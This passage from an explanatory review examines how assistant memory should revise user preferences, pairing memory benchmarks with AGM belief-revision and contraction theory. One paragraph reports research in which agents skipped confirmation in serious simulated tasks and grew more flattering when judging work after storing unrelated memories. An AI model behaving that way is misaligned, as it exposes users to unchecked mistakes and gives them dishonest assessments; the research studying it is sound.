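*STARK* (2026) instead uses a graph that links an earlier preference to a later one through the event between them. For example, "knee injury" could link "rooftop restaurants" to "ground-floor restaurants". This link explains a change well once somebody has noticed it, but an assistant that has just heard about the knee injury needs a link that already exists.

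Links between a preference and the things it depends on are hard to record in advance because someone has to foresee them. A taste for rooftops, for example, depends on healthy knees, the weather, the user's budget, who else is coming and whether any of them is afraid of heights. Links are more promising where the user has given a reason. If the memory contains "I order decaf because of my heart", the assistant can tell that a later message about the user's heart may affect the coffee preference.

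### A fixed schema

CUPMem doesn't need a link for every pair of notes. It sorts everything into ten domains, such as "health and mobility" and "routine and transport", which contain 33 slots. Six slots, including the user's home location and usual way of commuting, normally hold one value at a time, while the others, including lasting preferences, can hold several. This supplies the one-value rule that Kumiho's logic couldn't express. When a user reports a knee injury, CUPMem takes these steps:

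1. It extracts the new fact and files it under health and mobility.
2. It predicts which other parts of the schema the injury could affect, such as routine and transport.
3. It collects the old entries from all these parts, plus a limited number from elsewhere.
4. A language model decides whether to keep each entry, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown.
5. When a question comes in, the assistant answers from the entries still marked as active and rejects any premise that relies on a stale one.

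CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest gain was on questions with an outdated premise, where the model alone had scored zero. A status marker plausibly helps there because it flags the premise as false before the model starts to answer.

CUPMem recognised 91% of the same-attribute changes but acted on only 32%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the raw history, acted on 71%. Gemini is a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two designs. Still, the results show that marking old entries correctly isn't enough to produce good plans.

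The rooftop note would be a hard case for CUPMem. It would probably be filed among the user's lasting preferences, and the assistant would reconsider it only if the second step predicted that a bad knee could affect where the user likes to eat, or if the wider search happened to retrieve the note. The schema narrows where to look, but CUPMem still relies on a model to determine what the injury affects.

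Chao and colleagues fixed the schema before the evaluation and didn't use the benchmark's scenarios to design it. But the schema's ten domains largely overlap with the ten categories they used to generate those scenarios, so users with more unusual preferences would be a harder test. The extra processing also makes CUPMem more expensive, at about $0.37 per scenario compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

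### A model's judgement

An assistant can also leave the memory alone and have a model check each answer before the user sees it. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) define an answer as dependent on an attribute if changing the attribute's value would change the substance of the answer, whether or not the answer mentions the attribute.

By this definition, a list of weekend ideas in Seattle depends on where the user lives, even if that is never stated. A checker that looks for outdated claims in the text will tend to miss this dependence. When Sun and He had GPT-5.5 check drafts in this way, it found the outdated premise in 88% of answers to direct questions but only 38% of open-ended ones. Their system, StateAuditor, also lists what has changed about the user and compares the draft with each change. In the knee example, it would check whether the proposed booking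 suits somebody who can't climb stairs.

Ordinary code then checks that the quoted evidence exists and that the newer statement is in fact newer. In a test with deliberately faulty inputs, the code rejected all 900 cases with problems such as reversed dates or missing evidence. But it accepted all 290 cases in which the newer statement was genuine but didn't override the older one. Code can confirm that the user hurt a knee after asking for rooftops, but the model has to judge whether the injury rules out rooftops.

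Unlike Chao and colleagues, Sun and He measured both errors. They wrote 277 extra cases, 237 of which contained no conflict, and ran two versions of StateAuditor on them. The second version accepts a proposed change only if it passes the code's checks.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Score on STALE | 68.6% | 73.6% |
| Real changes caught in the extra cases | 97.5% | 87.5% |
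| Valid facts wrongly treated as outdated | 5% to 58%, depending on the type of case | 0% to 5% |

Without any checking, the same drafts scored 39.5% on STALE. The earlier version caught nearly every real change, but in the worst type of case it also rejected more than half of the facts that were still true. Judged on STALE alone, it would have looked like a clear success. The later version missed more real changes but wrongly rejected far fewer facts. Most users would probably prefer that, since most of what they say to an assistant changes nothing else in its memory.

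A model using its own judgement can also apply a preference where the user never meant it to apply. Lampinen (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, compared six frontier models with and without memories of earlier sessions. After users had asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents also skipped it in simulated tasks where mistakes were serious. Memories of users seeking emotional support made models more flattering when they later judged mathematical work and poems. The fault is closer to breaking Inclusion than Vacuity, because nobody had given up a preference and the agents acted on something that didn't follow from what the user had said. Lampinen traces some of the failures to how the models wrote their notes and others to how they applied them.

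These faults are consistent with AGM-Bench's finding that models tend to change beliefs that new information doesn't affect. But a model's judgement is the only one of the three methods likely to find a link as indirect as the one between a knee and a rooftop. It makes sense to use stored links where the user has given a reason, a schema to limit the search, and a model to judge the candidates. The tests should include many cases where nothing should change.

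### Replacing an entry or doubting it

Once the assistant has found the rooftop note, it could record that the user now prefers ground-floor restaurants, or only that the old note may not be safe to follow.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models infer the new preference. It simulates 360 users over six months, during which life events change their preferences without the users saying so. One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia and likes the assistant to comfort her with stories. Then the restaurant burns down and is rebuilt, she wins a heritage award, and she announces a run for the city council. By December, according to the answer key, she prefers step-by-step action plans.

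The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply from five options 52.8% of the time. On questions about changed preferences, more than a third of the models' wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the quarter expected by chance. The scores may be low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all answered wrong without seeing the history. Any clues in the wording of the replies therefore tended to point away from the right answer.

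People found the task difficult too. Three annotators answered each of about 900 questions, and their majority choice matched the answer key only 56% to 64% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreements to ambiguity about what the user now wanted. That seems right, because many people who run for office still enjoy stories. If careful readers can't agree on what an event implies, an assistant shouldn't store its guess as the user's preference.

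Benchmark designers also disagree about how people's preferences change. In HorizonBench, an event that changes any preferences changes between two and five at once. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how people like an assistant to behave, assumes minimal change, so each event changes one setting and leaves the others as they were. An assistant tuned to one of these benchmarks would probably spread changes too far, or not far enough, on the other. Both patterns come from the designers rather than from records of real users.

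Some memory software already infers preferences from very little evidence. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what memory systems record after an assistant proposes a way of doing things. LangMem recorded a general preference 79% of the time when the user accepted the proposal only implicitly, and 77% of the time when the user never took it up. Mem0 did so 22% and 10% of the time, respectively.

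In AGM terms, replacing the note with one saying that rooftop restaurants no longer suit the user is revision by ¬r, while doubting the note is closer to contraction by r. Revision is reasonable when the event leaves only one plausible value. For example, a user who has moved to Portland wants restaurants there, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. An injured knee leaves many possibilities open, so it justifies contraction at most.

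Even contraction may go too far, because the user probably still likes rooftops. The assistant could instead limit the note's scope, as Lu and colleagues do in their records. It could keep the rooftop note, add a separate note that the user can't manage stairs, and link the old note to the new one so that a search for restaurants also brings up the knee injury. LightMem's results suggest that this isn't enough alone, so the assistant should still check its proposed booking against the injury, as StateAuditor does.

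An assistant that is unsure whether a preference still holds could also ask the user. StateAuditor did this by answering first and then asking the user to confirm. Sun and He had language models assess 162 of these replies, all from cases with no conflict. Depending on the model, they rated 56% to 94% of the questions unnecessary and 10% to 42% intrusive. When StateAuditor left out such questions and only repaired answers that relied on outdated facts, its STALE score fell from 73.6% to 72.3%, and the share of answers it rewrote in cases with no conflict fell from 80% to 3%. Sun and He recommend this repair-only approach as the default wherever unnecessary questions are a serious drawback.

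In the restaurant example, the assistant can often avoid asking by finding a rooftop with a lift, which suits the user whether or not the knee has healed. The doubt about rooftops should also have an end date. Chao and colleagues chose dates for their questions by having a model estimate how long each new fact would matter, on the principle that a leg cast matters for weeks and a move to another city matters indefinitely. An assistant could set a similar date for the knee and go back to booking rooftops after that date. If it had replaced the note with "prefers ground-floor restaurants", it might still be avoiding rooftops years later.

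## How a sequence of changes should be handled

An assistant can update its memory correctly after one change in a user's preferences and still get the next one wrong. Suppose the vegetarian who said "I've started eating fish" writes some months later, "I eat meat again". The assistant should record that the user eats meat, but it also has to decide whether the user still eats fish, as most people would assume.

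The AGM postulates don't settle the matter because they determine only what the assistant believes after the message about fish, which is whatever holds in the most plausible situation with fish. Booth and Meyer (2011) point out in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* that the postulates don't restrict how the new plausibility ranking orders the other situations. The next revision depends on that order. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) describes the same gap as a lack of guidance on how an agent's strategy for revising should change.

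Delgrande and Jin (2012) write in *Parallel Belief Revision* that AGM's only notable consequence for two revisions in a row covers cases where the second sentence is consistent with the beliefs that result from the first. This doesn't apply here, because after the message about fish the assistant still believes that the user eats no meat, and "I eat meat again" contradicts that. The assistant could conclude that the user eats fish, conclude that the user doesn't, or draw no conclusion about fish, all without violating any AGM postulate.

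### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four conditions on iterated revision that restrict how the rest of the ranking can change. In the table, K ∗ p ∗ q means revising by p and then by q, q ⊨ p means that q implies p, and a "p-situation" is one in which p is true.

| Postulate | In symbols | In plain words | What it requires of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
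| C1 | If q ⊨ p, then K ∗ p ∗ q = K ∗ q | A general statement followed by a more specific one leads to the same beliefs as the specific one alone. | The p-situations keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If q ⊨ ¬p, then K ∗ p ∗ q = K ∗ q | If the later statement contradicts the earlier one, the agent ends up believing what it would have believed without the earlier one. | The situations where p is false keep their order among themselves. |
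| C3 | If p ∈ K ∗ q, then p ∈ K ∗ p ∗ q | If q alone would lead the agent to believe p, the agent also believes p when it learns p first and then q. | A p-situation that was more plausible than a situation without p stays more plausible. |
| C4 | If ¬p ∉ K ∗ q, then ¬p ∉ K ∗ p ∗ q | If q alone would not lead the agent to reject p, learning p first does not change that. | A p-situation that was at least as plausible as a situation without p stays at least as plausible. |

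For example, C1 means that hearing "I eat seafood" and then "I eat prawns" leaves the assistant with the same beliefs as hearing only "I eat prawns". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the intuition behind the postulates this way: when an agent learns p, situations where p is true become more plausible relative to those where p is false, but the plausibility order within each group stays the same. The postulates do not specify how large this shift should be.

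Meeting the AGM postulates doesn't guarantee meeting these four postulates. When Thielscher and Son extended both sets to groups of agents, a simple operator that satisfied all the AGM postulates failed one of the four.

C2 also affects how much a memory has to store. Suppose one user eats neither meat nor fish, and another eats only fish. Each says "I eat both now", and later "I don't eat both". By C2, the assistant should end up believing what it would have believed without the first message, which is that the first user eats neither and the second eats only fish. A memory that stores only current beliefs cannot do this, because the two records are identical after the first message.

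Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann used a related argument in *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* (1994) to prove that C2 is inconsistent with the AGM postulates. Friedman and Halpern explain in *Belief Revision: A Critique* that the inconsistency disappears if an agent revises its whole state, including its ranking, and not just its belief set. The assistants in the example then have the same beliefs after "I eat both now" but different rankings, so they can respond differently to the next message.

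### Fish, then meat

Three well-known methods of revision satisfy all the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates:

- Natural revision, usually credited to Boutilier, moves the most plausible p-situations to the bottom of the ranking and leaves the others in their old order.
- Restrained revision, which Booth and Meyer introduced, does the same but also breaks every remaining tie in favour of p.
- Lexicographic revision, which comes from Abhaya Nayak, ranks every p-situation below every situation without p.

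The table shows the vegetarian's original ranking and the ranking each method produces after "I've started eating fish". As before, 0 is the most plausible.

| Situation | Original | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats neither | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Eats fish only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eats meat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Eats both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three revision methods now lead the assistant to believe that the user eats fish but no meat. When the user then says "I eat meat again", the assistant picks the lowest-ranked situation with meat. Under restrained and lexicographic revision that is "both", so the assistant believes the user eats meat and fish. Under natural revision, "meat only" and "both" are still tied, so the assistant believes the user eats meat but no longer has any view on fish, even though the user directly said they eat fish and never took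 it back.

The four postulates allow all of this. In each column, "fish only" ranks below "both" and "neither" ranks below "meat only", as in the original, so C1 and C2 hold. "Fish only" also stays below "meat only", as C3 requires, and "both" never rises above "meat only", as C4 requires.

Natural revision drops the belief about fish because it changes the ranking as little as possible. If a new message contradicts what the agent believes after the previous one, natural revision gives the same beliefs as if the previous message had never arrived. Darwiche and Pearl objected with an example in which an observer sees an animal that looks like a bird and, when it comes closer, sees that it is red. An expert then says it isn't a bird. Natural revision makes the observer also give up the belief that it is red, although the expert said nothing about its colour.

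A further condition rules this out. Booth and Meyer proposed it, as did Jin and Thielscher independently, who called it Independence:

If ¬p ∉ K ∗ q, then p ∈ K ∗ p ∗ q.

Independence requires that an agent that learns p and then q still believes p, provided that q alone would not have led it to reject p. Let p be "eats fish" and q be "eats meat". Under the original ranking, "I eat meat again" would have left the assistant with no view on fish, so Independence requires it to keep believing that the user eats fish. Natural revision violates this requirement. Independence is stronger than C3 and C4 combined. If a situation with p was at least as plausible as one without p, it must become strictly more plausible than it after the agent learns p, so a tie between them cannot survive.

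With Independence, a user can also benefit from repeating a preference. Suppose the vegetarian repeats, "I don't eat fish," before any change of diet. The assistant already believes this, so its beliefs stay the same. But restrained and lexicographic revision now rank "meat only" below "both", so if the user later starts eating meat, the assistant will still believe that they don't eat fish. Natural revision doesn't change the ranking, so the repetition has no effect. Mem0's old NOOP operation treated repeated facts in much the same way.

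### When older information should win

Restrained and lexicographic revision give the same result for the vegetarian only because "meat only" and "both" started out tied. Suppose the assistant had originally thought that a vegetarian who returned to meat would probably still avoid fish, and so had ranked "both" at 3. After the message about fish, restrained revision keeps "meat only" more plausible than "both", so when the user says "I eat meat again", the assistant concludes that they eat no fish. Independence doesn't prevent this, because with that ranking the message about meat would by itself have led the assistant to reject fish. Under lexicographic revision, the assistant still concludes that the user eats both.

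Lexicographic revision is clearly better here, because the user's own statement about fish should outweigh the assistant's guess about how vegetarians change. But it gives every newer statement priority over every older one, and sometimes the older one should take priority. Booth and Meyer illustrate this with another red animal, and the same problem can arise with food. Suppose a user says, "I drink milk." The user's partner then mentions that everyone in the family who drinks milk also eats cheese. Later the user says, "I don't eat cheese."

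Lexicographic revision keeps the partner's rule because it is newer than the remark about milk, so the assistant concludes that the user, who eats no cheese, doesn't drink milk either. Restrained revision keeps the remark about milk and gives up the rule, at least if the assistant started with no other views about milk and cheese. That is the sensible answer, because the user knows what they drink and the partner was generalising.

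Booth and Meyer suggest choosing a method to suit the context. Judging by the examples, the choice for a preference memory should depend on the source. A direct statement from the user should generally outrank the assistant's old guesses, while a generalisation from somebody else shouldn't outrank what the user has said. This is again a judgement about credibility, and none of the postulates provides it.

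### Short answers with bullet points

C2 is the most criticized of the four Darwiche-Pearl postulates. Suppose an assistant knows nothing about a user, who asks for "short answers with bullet points" and a week later for "longer answers". Most people would write longer answers and keep the bullet points.

Suppose the assistant stored the original request as one sentence, "short and bulleted", and the user then asks for longer answers. The new request contradicts the old one, because a long answer is not "short and bulleted". C2 therefore requires the assistant to believe what it would have believed if the user had only ever asked for longer answers, so it loses the preference for bullet points. Switching between the three methods doesn't help, because they all satisfy C2.

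Splitting the original request into two inputs can help. The table shows what happens to the bullet points after the user asks for longer answers.

| How the assistant enters the original request | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Short and bulleted" | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| "Short", then "bulleted" | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| "Bulleted", then "short" | Kept | Kept | Kept |

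Before the user asks for longer answers, the assistant holds the same beliefs in all nine cases, and only the rankings differ. Under natural revision, the bullet points survive if the software happened to enter them before the length, and are lost otherwise. The order of entry is a poor reason for a user to lose their formatting.

Delgrande and Jin use a party example to make the same objection. Somebody reliable tells you that Alice and Bob both went, and you later learn that Alice didn't. C2 makes you give up the belief that Bob went, even if the two don't know each other. They also imagine loading a large body of knowledge into an agent as one long conjunction. If the agent then learns that a single item is false, it loses all the rest. The same could happen to a user who moves a profile from one assistant to another if the new assistant stored the whole profile as one input.

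*Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (2024), which bases revision on probabilities, also calls C2 debatable and shows that its own method can violate it.

### Is the objection fair?

Defenders of C2 can reply that the fault lies in how the assistant entered the request. Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, think C2 is too strong but call this criticism somewhat unfair. They argue that an agent would enter a whole conjunction at once only if its parts were somehow related. They also describe a case where C2 gives the right answer, in which a source supplies several pieces of information together and then changes its mind. For instance, a user reading on a phone might ask for "short answers with bullet points", then ask for "longer answers" back at a desk. The bullet points suited the small screen, so it makes sense to drop them along with the short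 answers.

Chopra and colleagues raise a different objection of their own to C2. Suppose you believe that George is an armed robber. A detective tells you that George has no criminal record, then corrects herself and says he has one, for either shoplifting or illegal gun possession. If you originally thought that George, if not a robber, had probably been caught with a gun, C2 makes you return to that suspicion. Chopra and colleagues find this unwarranted. However, you would have reached the same conclusion from the corrected information alone, so the example may just show that the original suspicion was too strong.

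Splitting a message into separate inputs can also let the second input undo the first. Suppose the assistant uses restrained revision and has entered "short" and then "bulleted". If the user now asks for "long answers in prose" and the assistant enters "long" and then "prose", entering "prose" undoes "long".

| Situation | After "short" and "bulleted" | After "long" |
|---|---|---|
| Short, bulleted | 0 | 1 |
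| Short, prose | 1 | 2 |
| Long, bulleted | 2 | 0 |
| Long, prose | 3 | 3 |

When the assistant revises by "prose", the most plausible situation is "short, prose", at rank 2, so it gives short answers to a user who just asked for long ones. Lexicographic revision avoids this mistake. Entering the new request as a single input would also avoid it, but C2 would then apply to the request as a whole.

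Delgrande and Jin propose solving this problem with parallel revision, in which an agent revises by a set of sentences at once. Revising by the set {short, bulleted} produces the same beliefs as revising by "short and bulleted", so the assistant accepts both parts. But the new ranking also records that if one part is false, the other probably still holds. So when the user asks for longer answers, the assistant keeps the bullet points. If the user had linked the two preferences, as with the phone, the assistant could revise by the single sentence instead.

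Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, develop this idea by extending ordinary methods of iterated revision to sets, using a technique that combines several rankings into one. They also point out that C2 is easy to adapt to sets. The adapted version protects the order only among situations in which every sentence in the set is false, so the user would have to reject both the short answers and the bullet points before the original request lost all its effect.

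Removing the negation of each new sentence from memory and then adding all the new sentences can produce a contradiction. This procedure extends the Levi identity, which handles a single sentence the same way. Suppose the new sentences are "the user wants short answers" and "the user wants bulleted answers", and the memory also contains the belief that the user never wants answers that are both short and bulleted. Removing "not short" and "not bulleted" needn't remove that belief, which conflicts with the two new sentences taken together.

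### Relevance against C2

Parallel revision keeps C2 for single sentences. Another response is to give up C2. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* proves that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates conflict with Rohit Parikh's axiom of relevance. Roughly, the axiom requires that if an agent's beliefs divide into separate topics, new information about one topic not change the agent's beliefs about the others.

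Parikh's axiom and C2 conflict over the bullet points. Once the assistant believes "short" and "bulleted", it has one belief about length and another about layout. A request for longer answers concerns only length, so the assistant should keep the bullet points under Parikh's axiom, but C2 says it must drop them if the original request was a single sentence.

Dalal's operator is one method that puts relevance first. It picks the situations that differ from the current beliefs in the fewest basic facts. From "short, bulleted", the nearest situation with long answers is "long, bulleted", which differs in one fact, while "long, prose" differs in two. The assistant therefore keeps the bullet points, no matter how it recorded the original request. Update, the operation for a user whose preferences have changed, gives the same result if it also measures closeness by the number of preferences that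 change. A user who asks for longer answers may well be reporting a change, which is another reason not to impose C2 on every message. But this approach works only if length and layout are separate facts in the assistant's language, so a builder has to decide which topics to separate.

A weaker condition would keep part of C2. Chandler and Booth report a suggestion by Chopra and colleagues to require only that

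K ∗ ¬p ∗ p = K ∗ p.

A later statement has to cancel an earlier one only when the two are exact opposites. If a user asks for "short answers with bullet points" and later for "longer answers", the second request is not the exact opposite of the first, so the assistant may keep the bullet points.

This seems a better default than C2 for a preference memory, because users often change one part of an earlier request and would be annoyed if they had to repeat the rest each time.

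### Stalnaker's coins

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker has a more elaborate counterexample to C2, which Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) examine in *When is an example a counterexample?* Two coins lie in closed boxes. Alice reports that coin 1 shows heads, and Bert reports that coin 2 shows heads. Then Carla reports that coin 1 shows tails, and Dora reports that coin 2 shows tails. Carla and Dora are more reliable than Alice and Bert. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, reports that coin 1 shows heads.

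Elmer has contradicted Carla but not Dora, so coin 2 presumably still shows tails. But if the agent took in Carla's and Dora's reports as one input, Elmer's report contradicts that input. By C2, the agent should then believe what it would have believed without Carla's and Dora's reports, which is that both coins show heads. The agent therefore accepts Bert's report on coin 2 again, although Dora overruled it and nobody has contradicted her.

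Pacuit and colleagues reply that the example omits how the reports are related. If Carla and Dora used the same method, Carla's mistake is a reason to doubt Dora too. They illustrate this with probability models. In the first, the reports are independent and each round is more reliable than the last. If a wrong report is 10, 100 and 1,000 times less likely than a right one in the first, second and third rounds, coin 2 is ten times as likely to show tails as heads. In another model, reports from the same round tend to be wrong together, and coin 2 is then about nine times as likely to show heads as tails.

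This is a better defense of AGM than of C2. In these models, the agent learns that Carla reported tails and that Elmer reported heads. Both can have made those reports, so the inputs never contradict each other and C2 never applies. An assistant could do the same by storing "the user asked for short answers in January" instead of "the user wants short answers", much as it could store what a sister said instead of accepting it. This would preserve the history, but C2 would no longer help determine what the user wants now. Pacuit and colleagues also concede that critics may not count their models as genuine belief change, because all the probabilities are fixed in advance.

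### A user who goes back and forth

Preferences can follow the same pattern as the coins. Suppose an assistant starts with no beliefs about the format a user prefers. The user asks for "short answers with bullet points" in January, "long answers in prose" in March and "short answers again" in June. The assistant then has to decide whether to bring back the bullet points.

| How the memory works | What it concludes in June |
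|---|---|
| Natural, restrained or lexicographic revision, with one input per message | Short, with bullet points |
| Lexicographic revision, with separate inputs for length and layout | Short, in prose |
| Overwrites a single note about format | Short, no view on layout |
| Overwrites separate notes for length and layout | Short, in prose |

These three messages could come from a user who switches between a phone and a desk, or from one whose taste in layout changed for good in March. The bullet points should return for the first user, because they belong with the short answers, but not for the second.

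With one input per message, the assistant remembers under all three methods that short answers used to come with bullet points. After March, it ranks "long, prose" at 0, "short, bulleted" at 1 and the two mixed formats at 2. This ranking is useful if the user alternates between two complete formats. But each switch only swaps the top two formats, so by the tenth switch the ranking is the same as it was after March. It includes the other format the user likes, but not how often, when or why the user has switched.

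If an assistant starts with no views and keeps every message with its date, linear merging of the messages, newest first, gives exactly the same beliefs as lexicographic revision. In the vegetarian example, this accepts the message about meat, then the one about fish, and skips "eats neither", so the assistant believes the user eats both. Sorting by date does not reproduce natural or restrained revision, because those sometimes give older information priority over newer. A system with the full list could still calculate their results by replaying the messages from oldest to newest, if it also knew the original ranking.

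Replaying is also more practical than storing a ranking of every possible situation, because just thirty yes-or-no preferences give more than a billion situations. Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, so large systems usually need approximations.

A memory that overwrites old preferences keeps much less information for handling later changes. If it stores preferences as separate notes, it gives the right answer about the vegetarian, since "eats fish" survives when "eats meat" replaces "eats no meat". But it can't satisfy C2, as the two users who said "I eat both now" showed, and it can't restore the format that used to go with short answers. Kumiho's "current" tags have the same limitation, although its chain of old revisions would allow a replay. A profile rewritten by a language model keeps only the history that the model included, and AGM-Bench found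 that models revise less reliably as changes accumulate.

When a user keeps alternating between preferences, the assistant should check whether they depend on context before accepting the result of any of these methods. Iterated revision treats each switch as evidence that the previous belief was wrong, but the user may have had two stable preferences all along. If the history shows that requests for short answers come from the phone and requests for long ones from the desk, the assistant should store "short with bullet points on the phone" and "long prose at the desk". These don't conflict, so neither needs revising. To find such a pattern, the assistant needs a log of when and where the user made each request, which neither a ranking nor an overwritten note contains.

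When there is no pattern, or the evidence for a change is weak, a gentler operation may fit better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one called improvement, which makes a sentence more plausible without necessarily making the agent believe it. Under improvement, repeated orders of salmon can add up, which they could not under credibility-limited revision. Suppose each order moves the vegetarian's two fish situations down by one rank. After one order, "fish only" ties with "neither" at the bottom, so the assistant is no longer sure that the user avoids fish. After two, "fish only" is the most plausible situation, and the assistant believes that the user eats fish. Improvement would be too slow for a plain statement such as "I've started eating fish", because the user would have to say it twice.

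## What should happen when a user takes something back

A user who once said "I'm vegetarian" can take it back in several ways. "I'm not vegetarian any more" reports a change in the user. "I never said I was vegetarian" corrects the assistant. "Forget that I'm vegetarian" asks the assistant to delete information that may still be true.

| Message | Operation | What the assistant should believe afterwards |
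|---|---|---|
| "I'm not vegetarian any more" | Update, or revision of a dated record | The user was vegetarian and now isn't. |
| "I never said I was vegetarian" | Contraction | Nothing either way about whether the user is vegetarian. |
| "Forget that I'm vegetarian" | Contraction, plus erasure if the user wants the record gone | Nothing either way. |

Contraction means that the assistant stops believing something, which is different from erasing it from storage. The assistant can stop believing a note that is still on disk, and it can keep believing something after the user deletes the original message if a summary repeats it.

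A memory that can only overwrite cannot handle the second and third messages well. *The Agent That Remembers What You Took Back*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, points out that a retraction may supply no new value, so such a system either invents one or ignores the message. The obvious value to invent is the negation, "the user is not vegetarian". But a user who objects to being misquoted may still not eat meat, and an assistant that stored the negation might suggest meat dishes to them.

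Storing a user's request to forget something can make matters worse, because the request repeats the information. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-5-nano facts about invented authors, then asked it to remove some of them. With the whole conversation in its context, the model answered 89% of questions about those facts correctly before the requests and 95% afterwards. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests may have moved the facts closer to the questions.

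A note meant to stop the assistant from relearning a secret can also reveal that secret, as "Don't infer that the user is pregnant" does. A broader note, such as "Don't draw conclusions about the user's health," reveals much less but rules out conclusions the user might welcome.

### The contraction postulates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six basic postulates for contracting a belief set K by a sentence p:

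| Postulate | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, p ∉ K ÷ p | The agent gives up p. |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | The agent gains no new beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | If the agent didn't believe p, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q | The wording of p makes no difference. |
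| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Adding p back restores every original belief. |

Storing the negation breaks Inclusion, because "not vegetarian" was not among the assistant's beliefs before.

Of the six postulates, only Recovery limits how much an agent may lose when it gives up a belief. Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Criticism of the Model*, describe an operation that satisfies the other five but discards everything except logical truths whenever it has to remove a belief.

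Recovery also gives the right answer in some everyday cases. In one of Fermé and Hansson's examples, someone feels in their left pocket for a latchkey, doesn't find it and stops believing they have it with them. Half a second later they find the key, and all their old beliefs return. A user who deletes a note by mistake and immediately restores it would expect the same.

### Cleopatra's children and a flatmate's prawns

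In the best-known counterexample to Recovery, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (d). A friend then explains that the book is a novel. The reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child, s ∨ d (∨ means "or"), and so must also give up s and d. A reliable source then says that she did have a child. The reader should accept this without returning to either specific belief, but Recovery restores both.

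The cause is the conditional (s ∨ d) → s, "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which nobody would think of removing. K contains it because it follows from s. The conditional is true if she had no children, so it can't help to show that she had one, and AGM contraction keeps it. When s ∨ d returns, this conditional yields s, and a matching one yields d.

The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose an assistant sees orders for salmon and prawns on a shared account and concludes that the user eats both. The user says, "Those were my flatmate's. Forget that I eat seafood." A month later the user mentions enjoying some seafood. Under Recovery, the assistant again believes that the user eats prawns, although its only evidence was the flatmate's order. If the user eats fish but is allergic to shellfish, the mistake could be dangerous.

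### In defence of Recovery

David Makinson, one of the three founders of the AGM model, replied that the counterexamples rely on information missing from the belief set. The reader believes there was a son only because of the book, but the belief set doesn't include that reason. Makinson argued that Recovery is acceptable for a "naked" theory, meaning a set of beliefs without the reasons for them. Hansson answered that people's actual beliefs always come with reasons. It is therefore unsurprising that nobody has found either a counterexample or a confirming example with naked beliefs.

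Another defender of Recovery, S. Glaister, argued that the counterexample misdescribes what the reader gives up. On learning that the book is a novel, the reader should contract by s ∨ d, s ∨ ¬d and ¬s ∨ d together. The second is logically equivalent to the conditional that causes the problem, (s ∨ d) → s, and the third to (s ∨ d) → d. After this contraction, adding s ∨ d back doesn't restore the belief in a son or the belief in a daughter. In the seafood example, the user is likewise withdrawing the orders as evidence, not just one conclusion drawn from them. But the assistant can't contract by the right sentences unless it knows which beliefs came from those orders, and a belief set doesn't record that.

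Replacing Recovery with a weaker postulate doesn't work for belief sets. Core-Retainment, which lets an agent retracting p remove a sentence only if it helped to imply p, looks much weaker but still implies Recovery. If the belief set K contains q, it also contains p → q. That conditional can't help to imply p, so the agent must keep it, and adding p back then yields q. Chopra and colleagues take this as a reason to trust Recovery, since it is hard to state the principle of minimal change for belief sets without it. *Recovery and epistemic residue* concludes that Recovery is reasonable for such sets as a useful over-simplification. That conclusion is fair for the theory, but it is a weak reason to build Recovery into a memory that stores a list.

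### Relevance and Core-Retainment

A belief base avoids the problem because nobody stores the conditionals. If the list contains "eats salmon" and "eats prawns", contracting by "eats seafood" removes both, and adding "eats seafood" later restores neither. Hansson's two postulates can then limit losses without implying Recovery. For a belief base A, suppose that contraction by p removes a stored sentence q:

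- Core-Retainment requires some A′ ⊆ A such that p ∉ Cn(A′) but p ∈ Cn(A′ ∪ {q}).
- Relevance requires the same, and also that A′ include everything the agent kept: A ÷ p ⊆ A′ ⊆ A.

Suppose the memory holds three notes: the user dines with Ana on Fridays, Ana eats no meat or fish, and Ana goes only to vegetarian restaurants. The first note, combined with either of the others, implies that Friday dinners must be vegetarian. If the user withdraws that conclusion, removing the first note is enough. Core-Retainment would let the assistant also remove the note about Ana's diet, because that note and the first together imply the conclusion. Relevance forbids this, because once the first note is gone, restoring the note about Ana's diet would not bring the conclusion back.

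The Encyclopedia also describes kernel contraction, which starts from the smallest sets of stored sentences that imply p and removes at least one sentence from each. Here the assistant could drop the note about dining with Ana, or both the note about what Ana eats and the one about where she eats. Either choice is logically acceptable, so the assistant needs to know what the user got wrong.

### Finding what followed from a retracted statement

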